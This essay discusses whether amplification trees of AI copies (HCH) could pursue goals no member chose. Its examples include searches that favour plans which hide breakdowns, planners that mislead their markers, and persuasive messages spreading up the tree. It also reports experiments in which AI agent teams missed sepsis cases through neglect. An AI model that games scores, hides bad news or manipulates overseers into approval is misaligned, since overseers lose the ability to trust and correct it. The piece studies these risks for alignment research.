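Two questions can be enough to give a tree an aim that nobody chose. In Christiano's example, a member asks "What does the user want?" and receives a description of the user's values. The member then asks "What behavior is best according to those values?" and acts on the reply. Both steps look harmless, but Christiano thinks they have made the group incorrigible by accident. The danger is unintended optimisation, in which the tree as a whole searches for high-scoring options although no member meant to start the search. Christiano also worries about messages that spread because members keep choosing them, which is a separate way the same problem can arise.

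### Where the goal enters

Suppose the user is a city's transport department. One member lists what it thinks the department wants: low fares, few delays and few complaints. The list is reasonable but leaves out the department's wish to keep control of its own trains. No search has started yet, and the department could add the missing item in a minute if it saw the list.

Another member then receives the list and is asked which behaviour would best satisfy it. The request doesn't mention that the list is a guess at someone's wishes, or whose. Judged by the list alone, checking it with the department takes time and gains nothing, and a plan that the department can cancel is riskier than one that it can't. The member might therefore answer sincerely by recommending a long contract that the department can't cancel. The list, with its omission, supplied the target, and the request for the best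 behaviour started the search.

Christiano's readers had trouble seeing what was wrong with the example, and he later said that he had been sloppy. He explained the problem in the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, a reply to him by the researcher Wei Dai. The two questions work well for predicting which action the user would judge best, but they are a bad way to decide what to do, even if the description is very good and the members search only mildly. Christiano would have the member ask what it should do, given that the description is its best guess at the user's values. A member with only a guess has a reason to learn more, whereas a member that judges actions by a fixed list gains nothing, by that list, from finding out that the list is wrong. Adding uncertainty to the list would not be enough, because the members also have to know that the values are the user's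 in order to tell what would count as learning about them.

Christiano applies the same caution to small requests. If someone wants toast, a member should ask for the fastest way to make it that leaves the user in control, or for a method and its drawbacks, rather than just the fastest way. A member who plans backwards from the toast may reach the step of making sure a meddlesome human can't interfere, and should recognise that this step is bad. Every member of the tree would have to be this careful. Christiano thought this looked doable but wasn't sure, and he expected such a tree to need more members to do equally good work.

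In the example, doing best by the list is the local task of the member who receives the request, so the goal is not quite divergent. An auditor could find it by reading the messages, as with the counters at YouTube. For the goal to be divergent, the tree would have to divide the search so finely that no member has all of it as a task.

### A thousand plans, ten at a time

Dividing a search is easy. Suppose the root wants the best transit plan and asks ten members for the best plan of one type each, such as trams or buses. Each of them assigns one possible network to each of ten more members, who each compare ten ways of running their network. Every member passes up the highest-scoring plan they have seen. The tree has 111 members, none of whom has compared more than ten plans, but it returns the highest-scoring plan out of 1,000. With six levels instead of three, it would return the best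 of a million.

No score is perfect. Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an error, and the values and errors are all independent draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from the standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the winning score is on average about 1.41 × 3.24, or 4.6. Values and errors vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of any score, and the winning plan's true value is about 2.3.

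| Plans compared | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

An observer who knows every plan's score and true value can always predict which of the 1,000 the tree will recommend by assuming that it maximises the score. If the observer instead assumes that the tree picks the best plan for the city, the prediction is right only about 13 per cent of the time, because the highest-scoring plan is seldom the most valuable.

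But that comparison is unfair to the tree. Members who wanted to help the city, and knew only the plans' scores, would also choose the plan with the highest score, because with errors like these a higher score always means a higher expected value. "Help the city, going by the scores" therefore predicts the tree's choice just as well. The city also gains from the wider search, even if it gets only half the value the score indicated. So far the observer has no reason to think that the tree wants anything but to help.

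The result changes if errors are occasionally enormous. Suppose that one plan in a hundred has a faulty score, with an error typically twenty times as large. Perhaps somebody misplaced a decimal point in the costs, or the plan runs trains in a way that keeps breakdowns off the record. The best-scoring of ten plans is still worth about 1.0, because such a small batch seldom contains a faulty score. But 1,000 plans include about ten faulty scores, and the winner is nearly always the plan whose fault raised its score the most. It scores about 30 but is worth about 0.1, hardly better than a plan picked at random.

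With faults like these, any score above about 5.4 is more likely to come from a fault than from a good plan. Members who knew this and wanted to help would reject a plan that scored 30, or at least ask why it scored so high. A tree best predicted by "maximise the score" would recommend it. An auditor could therefore tell the tree about the faults and see whether its recommendation changes.

Sensible members might notice the faulty scores without being told. A member at the bottom who saw nine ordinary scores and a 30 would surely be suspicious. Faulty scores are harder to spot higher up. On average, three or four of the ten plans that reach the root will have them, mostly in double figures, and the root may take so many excellent results as a sign that the search went well.

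So far every member has been asked to pick the highest score, so the goal still appears in the messages. Suppose instead that the members at the bottom choose the plans with the lowest costs, the members in the middle choose those with the fewest breakdowns, and the root chooses the one with the fewest complaints. The surviving plans will have low figures for all three, and keeping poor records is an easy way to get low figures. If the city then insists on a log of breakdowns, a wide enough search may turn up a plan that counts a broken train as "withdrawn". The tree would keep finding ways to hide bad news, although no member was trying to hide anything or had looked at more than one of the figures. This comes close to a goal that no member holds. A root that looked at all three figures and asked who had collected them could detect the problem and stop it.

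### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

In his 2018 critique, Yudkowsky recounts asking Christiano what a large tree would look like before anyone distilled it into a single model. As he recalls the answer, people who each lived for one day would pass around the phone numbers of other such people, and nobody would have any idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after Searle's thought experiment, and Christiano seemed to find the name funny but not unfair.

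Unlike Searle, Yudkowsky thinks that the room can understand Chinese even though the man in it doesn't. But if the room writes an order to a restaurant, the man can't make it reflect his own taste in food, because he doesn't know which symbols are about food. Similarly, Yudkowsky says that good people who each operate one element of a Turing machine can't direct it towards good ends, even if they may write a different symbol whenever they see fit, because they don't understand what the machine is doing. He thinks an agent's alignment extends only to what the agent understands.

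Yudkowsky wanted a concrete task that a tree of consulted copies could not do safely, and picked the invention of Hessian-free optimisation. This method trains neural networks using second derivatives, which measure how quickly a slope is changing, without writing out the full table of them, called the Hessian. The copies in this example know only arithmetic in the morning, can learn algebra by evening, and then stop. One can explain a second derivative to a beginner by comparing it to acceleration, but Yudkowsky could find no everyday comparison that would let somebody without calculus use the whole method in a design. If a tree of these copies did invent it, he argues, they must have been running a program that understood calculus when none of them did. Each copy would be like an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine, and could not tell whether the invention served a good purpose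 or a bad one.

The example is dated, because copies of a present-day language model already know calculus. But the argument applies equally to anything the copies do not understand, and a tree is most useful for questions that no single member could answer.

A tree might also become capable by trial and error. Yudkowsky suggests that with enough members it could run something like a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies its best candidates and keeps those the members approve of most. He expects this to produce a system that is smarter than the members and manipulates them into approving. In terms of the transit search, the members' approval is the score, and a persuasive falsehood gets a faulty score. Such faults would be more than rare accidents here, because the search would produce more of whatever had fooled the members before.

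Christiano agrees that aligned members can carry out unaligned optimisation, and that amplification fails if they do. He denies that misalignment appears merely because a system is large and its members are ignorant of the whole. He thinks it takes specific optimisation pressures, which designers can try to leave out, and the arithmetic gives this view some support. A tree that compared 1,000 plans with ordinary errors only benefited the city, even though no member saw more than ten of the plans. The harm required both a wide search and scores that could go badly wrong.

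Yudkowsky also doubts that people can check a program for unwanted behavior. They can easily confirm that it solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to confirm that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. He grants that a perfect imitation of a good person would avoid this problem, because it would have no purposes that the person lacked. Christiano doesn't expect perfect imitation to be possible. He relies instead on a smarter overseer, who can see some of the agent's reasoning, to notice when an action has an undesirable side effect.

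*Unexploitable search*, a later proposal, addresses a similar problem in tasks such as coding and research advice. These tasks have many correct answers, so an AI could pass every check on its honesty and still pursue something else over time through its choice among them. The paper proposes training AI systems in a zero-sum game in which, at equilibrium, none of them exploits that freedom. This is aimed at an AI that already has a purpose of its own, which a tree's members are supposed not to have. But the transit tree's three separate tests left it a similar freedom to choose among plans, and the choice went to plans with bad records, though nobody had planned that.

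### How far thinking can be split

Christiano traced much of the dispute to how far people can break thinking into pieces. If they can divide the invention of a new method into steps that each make sense to somebody, the tree doesn't have to rely on a program that no member understands, and the members' good intentions can affect the result. Otherwise, the tree must either run such a program or do without the invention. He hoped to settle the matter by trying simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

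Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* also questions whether members can split up helpfulness. People interpret a request using a sense of what the other person means and would mind, but they can't explain that sense, just as translators can't explain how they turn a sentence into another language. Members who see only small fragments of a request can't use this sense. They become "human transistors", in Wei Dai's phrase, and the tree takes requests too literally. Christiano called this objection reasonable but not decisive. He hopes to find a small core of reasoning that never starts a harmful search and becomes better at understanding people as the tree grows.

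The designer of a tree therefore faces a tradeoff. The small questions of meta-execution protect members from messages that could corrupt them, but a member who sees very little is also less able to notice that a request for the "best" behaviour has left out the user.

*When to Use Subagents* (2026) finds that delegation tends to help AI agents when there are few links between the parts of a task, and that a single agent often does better when each step depends closely on the others. In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a model to pass subtasks to new copies of itself, which could do the same. The model learned to solve much harder puzzles than those it had trained on, using trees up to ten levels deep. In each puzzle the agent has to make an object from parts that it may first have to make from other parts, so the puzzle is almost divided into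 subtasks already. The results show that deep trees of copies can work, but not that such trees can divide up an invention or a judgement about what somebody wants.

In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) propose an oversight method in which a planner would split tasks that are too hard for people to judge into subtasks that a human-level AI can both solve and judge. The planner's reward would depend on whether the complete solution is correct and on how well the pieces fit human values, but nobody would judge how well the complete solution fits those values. The method therefore depends on what they call part-to-complete generalization, meaning that aligned pieces lead to aligned wholes. They expect this to hold to some extent and call for experiments to measure it.

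They illustrate how it could fail with an AI that books a restaurant for a group. It has three subtasks: ask each guest for their favourite restaurants, find one that everybody likes, and book a table. Done in that order, they lead to one booking. But the AI could also book every restaurant that anyone mentions and only then look for one they have in common. Six guests with five favourites each would end up with thirty tables, although the AI had carried out each subtask correctly. This is a blunder and not a goal, since nothing in the procedure would find another way to get thirty tables if the restaurants refused. But it shows that the fault can lie entirely in how the subtasks are combined, so inspecting them individually won't reveal it.

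Mai and colleagues suggest limiting how the planner can combine subtasks. A rule against placing one loop inside another could have prevented the thirty bookings. They also suggest showing the human-level AI a summary of the complete solution. They warn against making subtasks too simple, because the complicated reasoning then moves into the step that combines them, so keeping the questions small may not be enough to make a tree safe.

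According to *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), when one agent sets another's subgoal, the pair has some freedom over goals, beyond each agent's freedom over methods. As a tree grows longer, it becomes more complex, and the human's original request constrains its later subgoals less and less. That makes it easier for a search to drift but does not determine where it will go, and different branches could drift in different directions. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) concludes, from transcripts of agents at work, that splitting tasks narrows ethical reasoning.

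### Knowing which searches to avoid

Christiano thinks that members need more than good sense to prevent unintended optimisation. They would have to understand which kinds of optimisation make a group incorrigible, and avoid starting them. A sufficiently paranoid person today might conceivably manage this, but Christiano mainly hopes that researchers will develop a better theory.

Yudkowsky doubts that the tree would be of much use to someone who had such a theory. He argues that anyone who could inspect a single step of reasoning and tell whether steps like it would add up to an aligned and intelligent whole would already know how to build an aligned AI directly. People don't build aeroplanes, he says, by combining many birds. Christiano's exchange with Wei Dai contains a partial answer. If a procedure were safe and correct but far too slow to use, amplification could train a fast model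 to approximate it. This seems right, but somebody would still have to find the safe procedure.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, is more optimistic about the people in the tree. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), he points out that HCH consists entirely of humans and that its designers can control what those humans do. He hopes designers can therefore ensure that all the optimisation comes from the humans themselves, though he accepts that the humans might accidentally carry out a misaligned policy. Elsewhere he has said that HCH is "just a bunch of humans after all", and that you can instruct them not to run arbitrary Turing machines.

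One reader answered that human society is also a bunch of humans, and that it often does things no single intelligent person would have chosen. Defenders of amplification reply that people in society compete for money and power, while copies of one person would not. One defender imagined a world of Yudkowsky copies who would watch for drift in their institutions and correct it as soon as somebody pointed it out. Critics reply that most people in real bureaucracies mean well, and that bureaucracies fail mainly because information does not reach the people who need it. Government intelligence services exist to inform a decision-maker at the top, much as a tree informs its root, and one critic saw no sign that they work better than other bureaucracies.

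The critics are probably right that goodwill doesn't make an organisation work, but poor information usually makes a bureaucracy slow or mistaken, and its mistakes need not all favour the same outcome. The comparison with bureaucracies is therefore better evidence that a tree would give bad advice than that it would pursue a goal of its own.

Hubinger's instruction could also make the tree much less capable. If each member sees only a few words, it is unclear how the tree could do anything difficult unless members follow procedures they don't understand. Hubinger accepts this and would let members see much more, but he thinks it is an objection to the tree's usefulness, not its aims. Another reader pointed out that one can't set usefulness aside so easily, because a tree that answers only arithmetic questions is trivially safe. Hubinger agreed and restated his view as a prediction that careful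 people with careful instructions are more likely to form a tree that is too weak than a misaligned one.

A ban on arbitrary programs would not have stopped the transit search, in which each member only compared ten plans. William Saunders, who has also worked on amplification, noted that designers would need further rules, such as one against searching through all possible texts for the one that wins the most approval. He thinks a tree that can solve a problem without searching is more likely to be safe, but he worries that many problems may have no such solution.

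Training can also reintroduce a search for approval. Hubinger's case depends on training the model to imitate a person who consults it, so that the training would ideally produce a tree of humans. If developers instead reward the model for answers that people approve of, he expects it to learn to win approval, which is easier to get dishonestly. Gandhi and colleagues trained their trees with rewards. In one set of tests, on very long transcripts of games, another language model judged whether each copy had succeeded at its subtask. The copy that had delegated the work received its own reward plus 0.4 times the share of its subtasks that succeeded. A copy that did its own job perfectly therefore earned 1.4 if all its subtasks passed and 1.2 if half of them did. This rule could favour copies that set subtasks the judge is likely to pass. Often that is just good delegation, but the training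 now selects partly for the judge's approval, whatever instructions the copies receive.

### Running a program that nobody understands

If members end up carrying out the steps of a program, one can ask whether the tree has the program's goal. Suppose the program plays chess. As with Dennett's chess computer in the Game of Life, the practical way to predict the tree's moves is to assume it is trying to win, even if no member knows there is a game.

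A program's goal becomes the tree's goal only to the extent that the program determines the tree's answer. A tree that consults a chess program therefore need not have the general goal of winning at chess. If a city asks about trams, the chess program explains nothing about the answer. The root keeps control of the answer if it can judge the program's output and treats it as advice, but leaves control to the program if it forwards the output unread or has no means of judging it. Christiano makes a similar point about individuals in the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, where he says that a long computation he carries out can be unaligned even though he is aligned.

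Whether any member holds the program's goal depends on how the tree got the program. If the root chose a chess program in order to win, the root holds the goal. But a member might find a program labelled as a transport planner and run it in good faith, when its author wrote it to make cities dependent. Then the author holds that goal but no member does, and the case is more like fraud than something the tree did to itself.

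The tree could also write the program. Suppose the members generate thousands of candidate planners, test each one on sample questions and keep the one that scores highest. A planner that misleads the markers may outscore one that gives excellent advice. If the misleading planner wins, the tree will follow a goal that no member holds and no author put there. How likely this is depends on how many candidates the members try and how easily the marking goes wrong. Members who followed Christiano's advice would not hand over decisions to a planner just because it scored highest.

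## Selection among the answers passed up the tree

The members of a tree choose between messages as well as between transit plans. A member with ten replies can't repeat them all, so it includes some of their content in its own answer and drops the rest, and the member above does the same with that answer. Christiano worries that this repeated choosing puts selection pressure on the patterns that travel through the group, and that some of these patterns may become powerful optimisers that resist correction. This could happen even if no member ever asked for the best option.

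### "Urgently needs to know X"

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher who thinks of HCH as an infinite bureaucracy, gives the example of a member far down the tree who ignores its question and replies that whoever is asking at the top "urgently needs to know X", followed by an argument. If the member above finds the argument persuasive, it includes the message in its own answer. How far the message gets depends on how readily people pass it on, which may have little to do with whether it is correct. A very large tree will produce many such messages, and members choose between them at each level, so any message that reaches the top has been selected over an enormous number of others.

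Good intentions don't prevent this selection. Suppose a member comparing suppliers of tram brakes reads something that convinces it the city is about to make a terrible mistake. It passes the warning on because it wants to help, and a member that didn't care about the city would have no reason to mention it. The city will be grateful if the warning is about a real crack in a bridge, but the member has the same motive for passing on a warning that is alarming and false.

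Wentworth compares this to what some writers call unconscious economics, the idea that selection can shape an industry even if nobody in it is deliberately responding to incentives. He also points out that people tend to leave out evidence against their own answers by reflex, and copies of people would have the same reflex. Leaving it out makes an answer more convincing, so the answer gets further up the tree.

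### Ten levels

A small model with invented numbers shows how much the size of the tree matters. Each member consults ten others, and the root is ten levels above the bottom. A member at the bottom produces the message with probability 0.0001. Any other member who receives it in at least one reply passes it on with probability 0.3. If pₙ is the chance that an answer from level n contains the message, then

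pₙ₊₁ = 0.3 × (1 − (1 − pₙ)¹⁰)

The term (1 − pₙ)¹⁰ is the chance that none of the ten replies contains it.

| Levels above the bottom | Chance if members pass it on with probability 0.3 | Chance if they pass it on with probability 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.0009 | 0.000025 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.000006 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.0000016 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.0000004 |
| 10 (the root) | 0.29 | 0.0000001 |

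While the chances are small, each level multiplies them by roughly the number of members consulted times the probability of passing the message on. If each member consults ten others, a probability of 0.3 gives 10 × 0.3 = 3, so the chance triples at each level. A probability of 0.05 gives 0.5, so the chance halves at each level and the message dies out. The threshold is 1, so this tree is safe from this kind of message only if members pass it on less than one time in ten.

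The threshold can also be understood by counting down from the root. The message reaches the city only through an unbroken chain of members willing to pass it on. A willing member has on average three willing members directly below it, so the chains connect a willing root to about 200,000 members at the bottom, of whom about twenty will have produced the message. If the average is only one half, the chains soon run out.

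The figure levels off near 0.29 because the root by then receives the message in about 96 per cent of cases and, like every other member, passes it on only three times in ten. A root much stricter than the other members could keep the message out of the final answer, but many answers lower in the tree would still contain it.

A narrower tree does better. If each member consults three others, the tree needs 21 levels to have the same ten billion members at the bottom. With a pass-on probability of 0.3, the chance that an answer contains the message falls by a tenth at each level, and the root's answer contains it about once in 90,000 runs.

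The selection shows up when there are two kinds of message. Suppose that members pass on dull warnings with probability 0.05 and gripping ones with probability 0.3, and that the bottom of the tree produces a thousand dull warnings for every gripping one. A gripping warning is six times as likely to get through each level, so over ten levels it is 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, times as likely to reach the root. Gripping warnings are therefore about 60,000 times as common as dull ones in the root's answers, although no member was looking for gripping warnings.

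The model leaves a lot out. Only members at the bottom level can start a message. If any member could start one with probability 0.0001, a message that members pass on with probability 0.05 would settle at about 0.0002 instead of vanishing. The model also treats a member who hears the warning three times like one who hears it once. Some readers would take three replies as confirmation, while others would find it odd that questions about brakes, tickets and tunnels had all produced the same warning. The model also sets no limit on the length of an answer, though in a real answer one warning may crowd out another.

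The model also keeps the message's wording fixed, but a message could become an optimiser only if its wording changed. Members paraphrase, so variants would arise, and the ones readers repeated most would become common. Ten levels allow only ten rounds of this, which is very few by the standards of biological evolution. A shared memory would allow many more rounds, as would repeated distillation if each new model learned from answers that already contained the message. The most worrying variant would get members to help spread it, for instance by including a request that each reader consult ten copies on how best to convince the member above. Members would then be planning the persuasion, while each believed it was helping to deliver a warning.

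### Exaggerated human nature

Charlie Steiner, another writer on alignment, asks which patterns would last in HCH even if nobody tried to spread them. He introduces the problem with a scene from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, in which Harry wants the two prime factors of 181,429. Harry expects a sheet of paper from his future self with a pair of numbers on it. He plans to check the pair and send it back in time if it is right, or send the next pair if it is wrong. He thinks only the right pair would make a consistent loop. The paper arrives with the words "DO NOT MESS WITH TIME" in shaky handwriting, and Harry is so frightened that he copies the words and sends them back. He had in effect set up a search for any message that its reader would copy, which included this warning as well as the correct factors.

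Steiner calls such patterns attractors: small sets of messages where a member who receives one responds with another from the same set. Answers going up the tree also depend on the question and on the other replies, so here Steiner requires only that the response will probably stay in the set. If it stays nine times in ten, the pattern lasts about ten levels on average.

An attractor lasts only if errors in copying it tend to be corrected. A member who reads a very sad reply may write a sad one, and if the reply was slightly less sad than usual, the member's own temperament may make up the difference. A pattern of flashing lights that somehow compelled viewers to reproduce it would be a poor attractor, because a single copying error could stop it from affecting the next viewer. Steiner therefore expects the biggest attractors to look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human behavior. They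 might include a way of framing the problem that everyone adopts after seeing it once, a persuasive case for working on something else, a joke too good not to share, or a seductive conspiracy theory. Some may be harmless or even good, since careful answers may encourage more careful answers. But Steiner expects attractors to make the tree's answers worse on the whole, because they would last through human psychology rather than sound reasoning.

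Steiner argues that two features of HCH make attractors more likely than in ordinary life. One is that all the members are the same person, and the threshold model shows how much this can matter. Suppose again that members pass a message on 5 per cent of the time. If each member decides independently, the message reaches the city once in ten million runs. Now suppose the average is still 5 per cent but the decision depends on the topic, so that every member passes the message on for one question in twenty and no member does for the rest. The bottom of the tree produces about a million copies of the message, so it is certain to get through when members pass it on, and its overall chance of reaching the root is 5 per cent.

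The other feature is that the messages are narrow. In Steiner's version of HCH, each member works for about two weeks and then sends up only a text, and whoever reads it expects an answer. People, by contrast, carry their whole memory from one day to the next, including doubts they couldn't put into words.

One reader objected that if copies of today's researchers would end up in a strange attractor, the researchers are presumably heading for it too, so HCH is no worse than carrying on as we are. Steiner agreed that human life can also have attractors but thought that identical members and narrow messages could make them larger, longer-lasting and stranger. The reader also suggested replacing the one person with a whole community of researchers, which would at least reduce the sameness.

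Attractors also make it harder for the root to correct itself. A conscientious root that knows it may be stuck in an unproductive way of thinking should ask the tree for whatever arguments would change its mind. Steiner thinks the tree will then return attractors, because the root has asked for messages that strongly affect people like itself.

### Copies who share their values

Much of Wentworth's wider case against HCH relies on how real bureaucracies behave, and Wei Dai doubts that HCH would behave the same way. Copies of one person have no competing interests, and they are easy to add, so a tree can use more coordinators where a firm has to limit them to save money. Wei Dai points out that nearly all economists' models of why firms and markets go wrong assume that the participants want different things. Without that assumption, most of the inefficiency in the models disappears.

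Wentworth replies that credit and prices carry information as well as incentives. He has worked at start-ups where about twenty people mostly wanted the same thing and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another participant described a shared house early in the Covid pandemic, where the housemates spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaways and walks. They replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection that somebody brought home. They all trusted each other to report honestly, but the price still saved a great deal of argument because each person could see from it what a risk cost the others.

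Wei Dai can answer that a tree has almost unlimited free labour to devote to problems of information. But the selection of messages doesn't depend on conflicting interests or a shortage of staff. Shared values remove office politics from the threshold model but don't change its arithmetic, and a larger staff adds levels that a message must pass through.

It is much less clear how strong the effect would be in practice. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah, who is more hopeful about trees, accepts that selection of this kind could turn out to be a major problem, but sees no good real-world evidence that it alone makes teams not worth having. Shah also notes that identical members need to work out a protocol only once, so a tree could use far more elaborate rules than an office could, such as sending every off-topic warning to a separate group for checking. Even Wentworth doesn't expect selection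 to cripple a society of his own copies, since they would be watching for it, though he adds that most people probably think this about their own copies and that most of them are probably wrong.

Another reader suggested that HCH is vulnerable mainly because its members rarely test anything against the world, and imagined giving each member a laboratory. Wentworth said this would make him a lot more optimistic. In the model, members who would otherwise pass the message on three times in ten need to catch it by experiment more than two-thirds of the time to bring the tree below the threshold. That rate seems achievable for a claim that the ground is unsound, which a survey could settle. Experiments would not help with a claim that the city has misunderstood its own values, and claims that no one can check would then have an advantage over the rest.

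### Voting, and smaller questions

Christiano thinks the problem is probably solvable with two methods that apply to groups as well as individuals. One of them, reliability amplification, deals with members who go wrong by chance. Without it, failures accumulate through the tree, so ten steps that each fail 1 per cent of the time give a result that fails almost 10 per cent of the time.

In Christiano's proposal, three copies discuss a question and each suggests an answer. They then vote for every answer they approve of, and the group picks at random among those with the most votes. Let ε be the small chance that a copy is bad. The chance that two of the three are bad is about 3ε², which is tiny. The chance that one is bad is about 3ε, and if the other two could do no better than pick at random, the group would choose the bad answer a third of the time, giving a failure rate of about ε, the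 same as for a single copy. Any gain therefore depends on good copies recognising one another's answers as good. Christiano accepts that this may fail. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and a copy with one good answer can't tell that another is also good, no vote will bring the failure rate below 1 per cent. A bad copy that is much cleverer than the others could also persuade them to approve its answer.

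Voting helps with Wentworth's message if the copies decide independently. Suppose that a group of copies takes each member's place and passes the message on only if a majority agrees. With three copies, the probability of passing it on falls from 0.3 to 0.22, and it takes nine to get it just below the threshold of 0.1. But voting makes the most persuasive messages more likely to be passed on. If a message persuades any one copy with probability 0.6, a majority of nine will pass it on with probability 0.73.

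Security amplification is meant to deal with messages like these by using meta-execution to split each query into pieces too simple to carry them. A query is simple if a person making up harmless queries at random would be fairly likely to produce it. Christiano supposes that half the time the person invents a larger query and takes one of its subqueries. "When did it happen?" is then simple, because it could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression, the effects of the Spanish flu or many other things. If a query has N subqueries, a subquery is sure to be simpler than the original as long as nobody could guess the original from it with a probability above 1/(2N). For 16 subqueries that limit is 1/32, so each one has to leave out about 5 bits of information about the original.

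The splitting must end in questions that are safe as they stand, and Christiano thinks people could test whether they are. One person writing a query every thirty seconds for a working year would produce about 200,000, and ten people would produce two million. If they looked for dangerous queries on purpose, they might find them ten to a thousand times as often as by chance, so they could test the equivalent of the 10⁸ random queries that he expects to be safe.

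A clean result would be reassuring, but it would show only that such queries are probably rarer than three in 10⁸. The tree in the model has about eleven billion members, so even at that rate more than 300 of them could go wrong. If each bottom-level member started a message with that probability, and others passed it on with probability 0.3, the message would appear in the root's answer about 0.2 per cent of the time, and each extra level would roughly triple that figure. The test also looks only for messages that make a member stop cooperating, so it would miss a sad reply or a catchy way of framing the problem. It could miss Steiner's attractors too, since they can form from steps that each look reasonable.

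For persuasive arguments, Christiano would have members examine the structure of an argument without reading it whole, then examine how they had examined it, and so on. He thinks this could fail completely if an argument were convincing in full, in outline, in an outline of the outline, and so on without end, because no amount of splitting would then expose the problem. He has trouble thinking of a plausible example that is also plainly wrong, and suspects that people would have good reason to accept an argument that survived so much checking. This is a fair point about arguments, but less so about moods and jokes. Christiano later added that meta-execution can't do the job on its own. He describes the spread of patterns in groups as complicated and confusing, and says the tools for analysing it are still missing.

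Steiner gives a modest reason to hope that attractors can be removed. Nobody designs them, so changing the members' instructions or the person they imitate may be enough to get rid of one. Messages designed by an adversary can be almost impossible to rule out, because the adversary will look for another.

### The tree, the message or nobody

Suppose the tree tells every city it advises to commission a full transport review before building anything, and that only the tree can carry out the review. An auditor traces this advice to a warning that began near the bottom of the tree and spread. Something in the tree seems to be seeking more reviews, but it isn't obvious what.

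*Two Tales of AI Takeover* discusses a similar puzzle about an ant. A parasite infects the ant and makes it climb to the top of a blade of grass every night, where a grazing animal may eat it, completing the parasite's life cycle. The essay argues that the ant is best modeled as incoherent over a whole day, because no single outcome accounts for everything it does. An observer who knows about the parasite can do better by ascribing one goal to the ant and another to the parasite, and asking which of them is in control at the time.

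Many messages are best explained without attributing the goal to anyone. If the warning about reviews is a fixed sentence that members repeat, the rate at which they pass it on predicts where it will turn up, and saying that it "wants" to spread doesn't improve the prediction. The same is true of sad replies, which don't get round obstacles. If members had to answer in numbers, the sadness would stop.

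The message becomes a better candidate for the intentional stance when, like the parasite, it keeps reaching the same result by different means. For example, the members above may learn to ignore warnings about reviews, and the variants that now get through may call the review a safety inspection. Other variants may get members to plan the next step. An observer who assumes that these messages are directed at getting repeated could then predict new variants before seeing them. The members who pass them on have also adopted an aim, since they want the city to hear the warning, but none of them wants the message to spread for its own sake. If the auditor deletes every version of the message and the tree goes back to giving ordinary advice, the goal belonged to the message rather than the tree, much as curing the ant would end the climbing.

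The tree itself is the better candidate if the deletion doesn't work. Suppose new warnings appear within a few runs, perhaps about certificates or staff training, and also keep cities coming back. No single message would explain this, and each member delivering a warning would only be trying to inform. The cause would be what the copies find worth passing on and how many times they choose.

That would make the goal hard to find by examining a single copy. If each copy is 1.2 times as likely to pass on a warning that brings the city back as one that doesn't, an auditor who questions one copy will see a slight preference and may reasonably attribute it to caution. Over ten levels, the advantage compounds to 1.2¹⁰, or about six to one.

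## What experiments on teams of AI agents show

Researchers can look for such effects in real groups of language models, but they have mostly studied small teams rather than deep trees. These teams often act differently from a single copy of the same model, but it is less clear whether a team-level goal would predict the difference better than neglect, ordinary error or conflicting instructions.

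### A manager and eight coders

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had teams write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One copy of a model managed the team, split the work into eight parts and gave each part to another copy. These coders shared a folder but could not message one another. For comparison, a single copy wrote the whole program.

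No program could meet both aims in the instructions, which were to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost per patient to 1,000 dollars or less. Treating a patient cost 4,000 dollars and discharging one cost 500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them and discharging everyone else would cost 1,445 dollars per patient. A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 people, so it would miss at least half the cases.

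Teams generally missed more cases than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the team caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. The researchers also had teams build a news recommender, where the most popular articles were mostly false. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's results on one task therefore did not reliably predict how a team of its copies would do on another.

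Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real patient data, and so less likely to notice that it missed cases. When a coder did notice, it often treated the problem as outside its part of the work. The researchers had another language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the program, seen harm and tried to fix it. They then calculated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team these three behaviours explained.

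| Arrangement | Extra cases caught, in points | After allowing for the three behaviours | Share accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 12 | 62% |

The safety lead was one coder whom the manager made responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file. The document, which the manager wrote before splitting the work, seems to have helped by making the coders more cautious within their own parts. Only the two together reliably brought teams up to the level of a single agent. Having agents review one another's work did not, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the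 safety of the whole.

The calculation can't prove that neglect caused the gap. The model that read the transcripts was also told beforehand how many cases each program had missed, which may have biased its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

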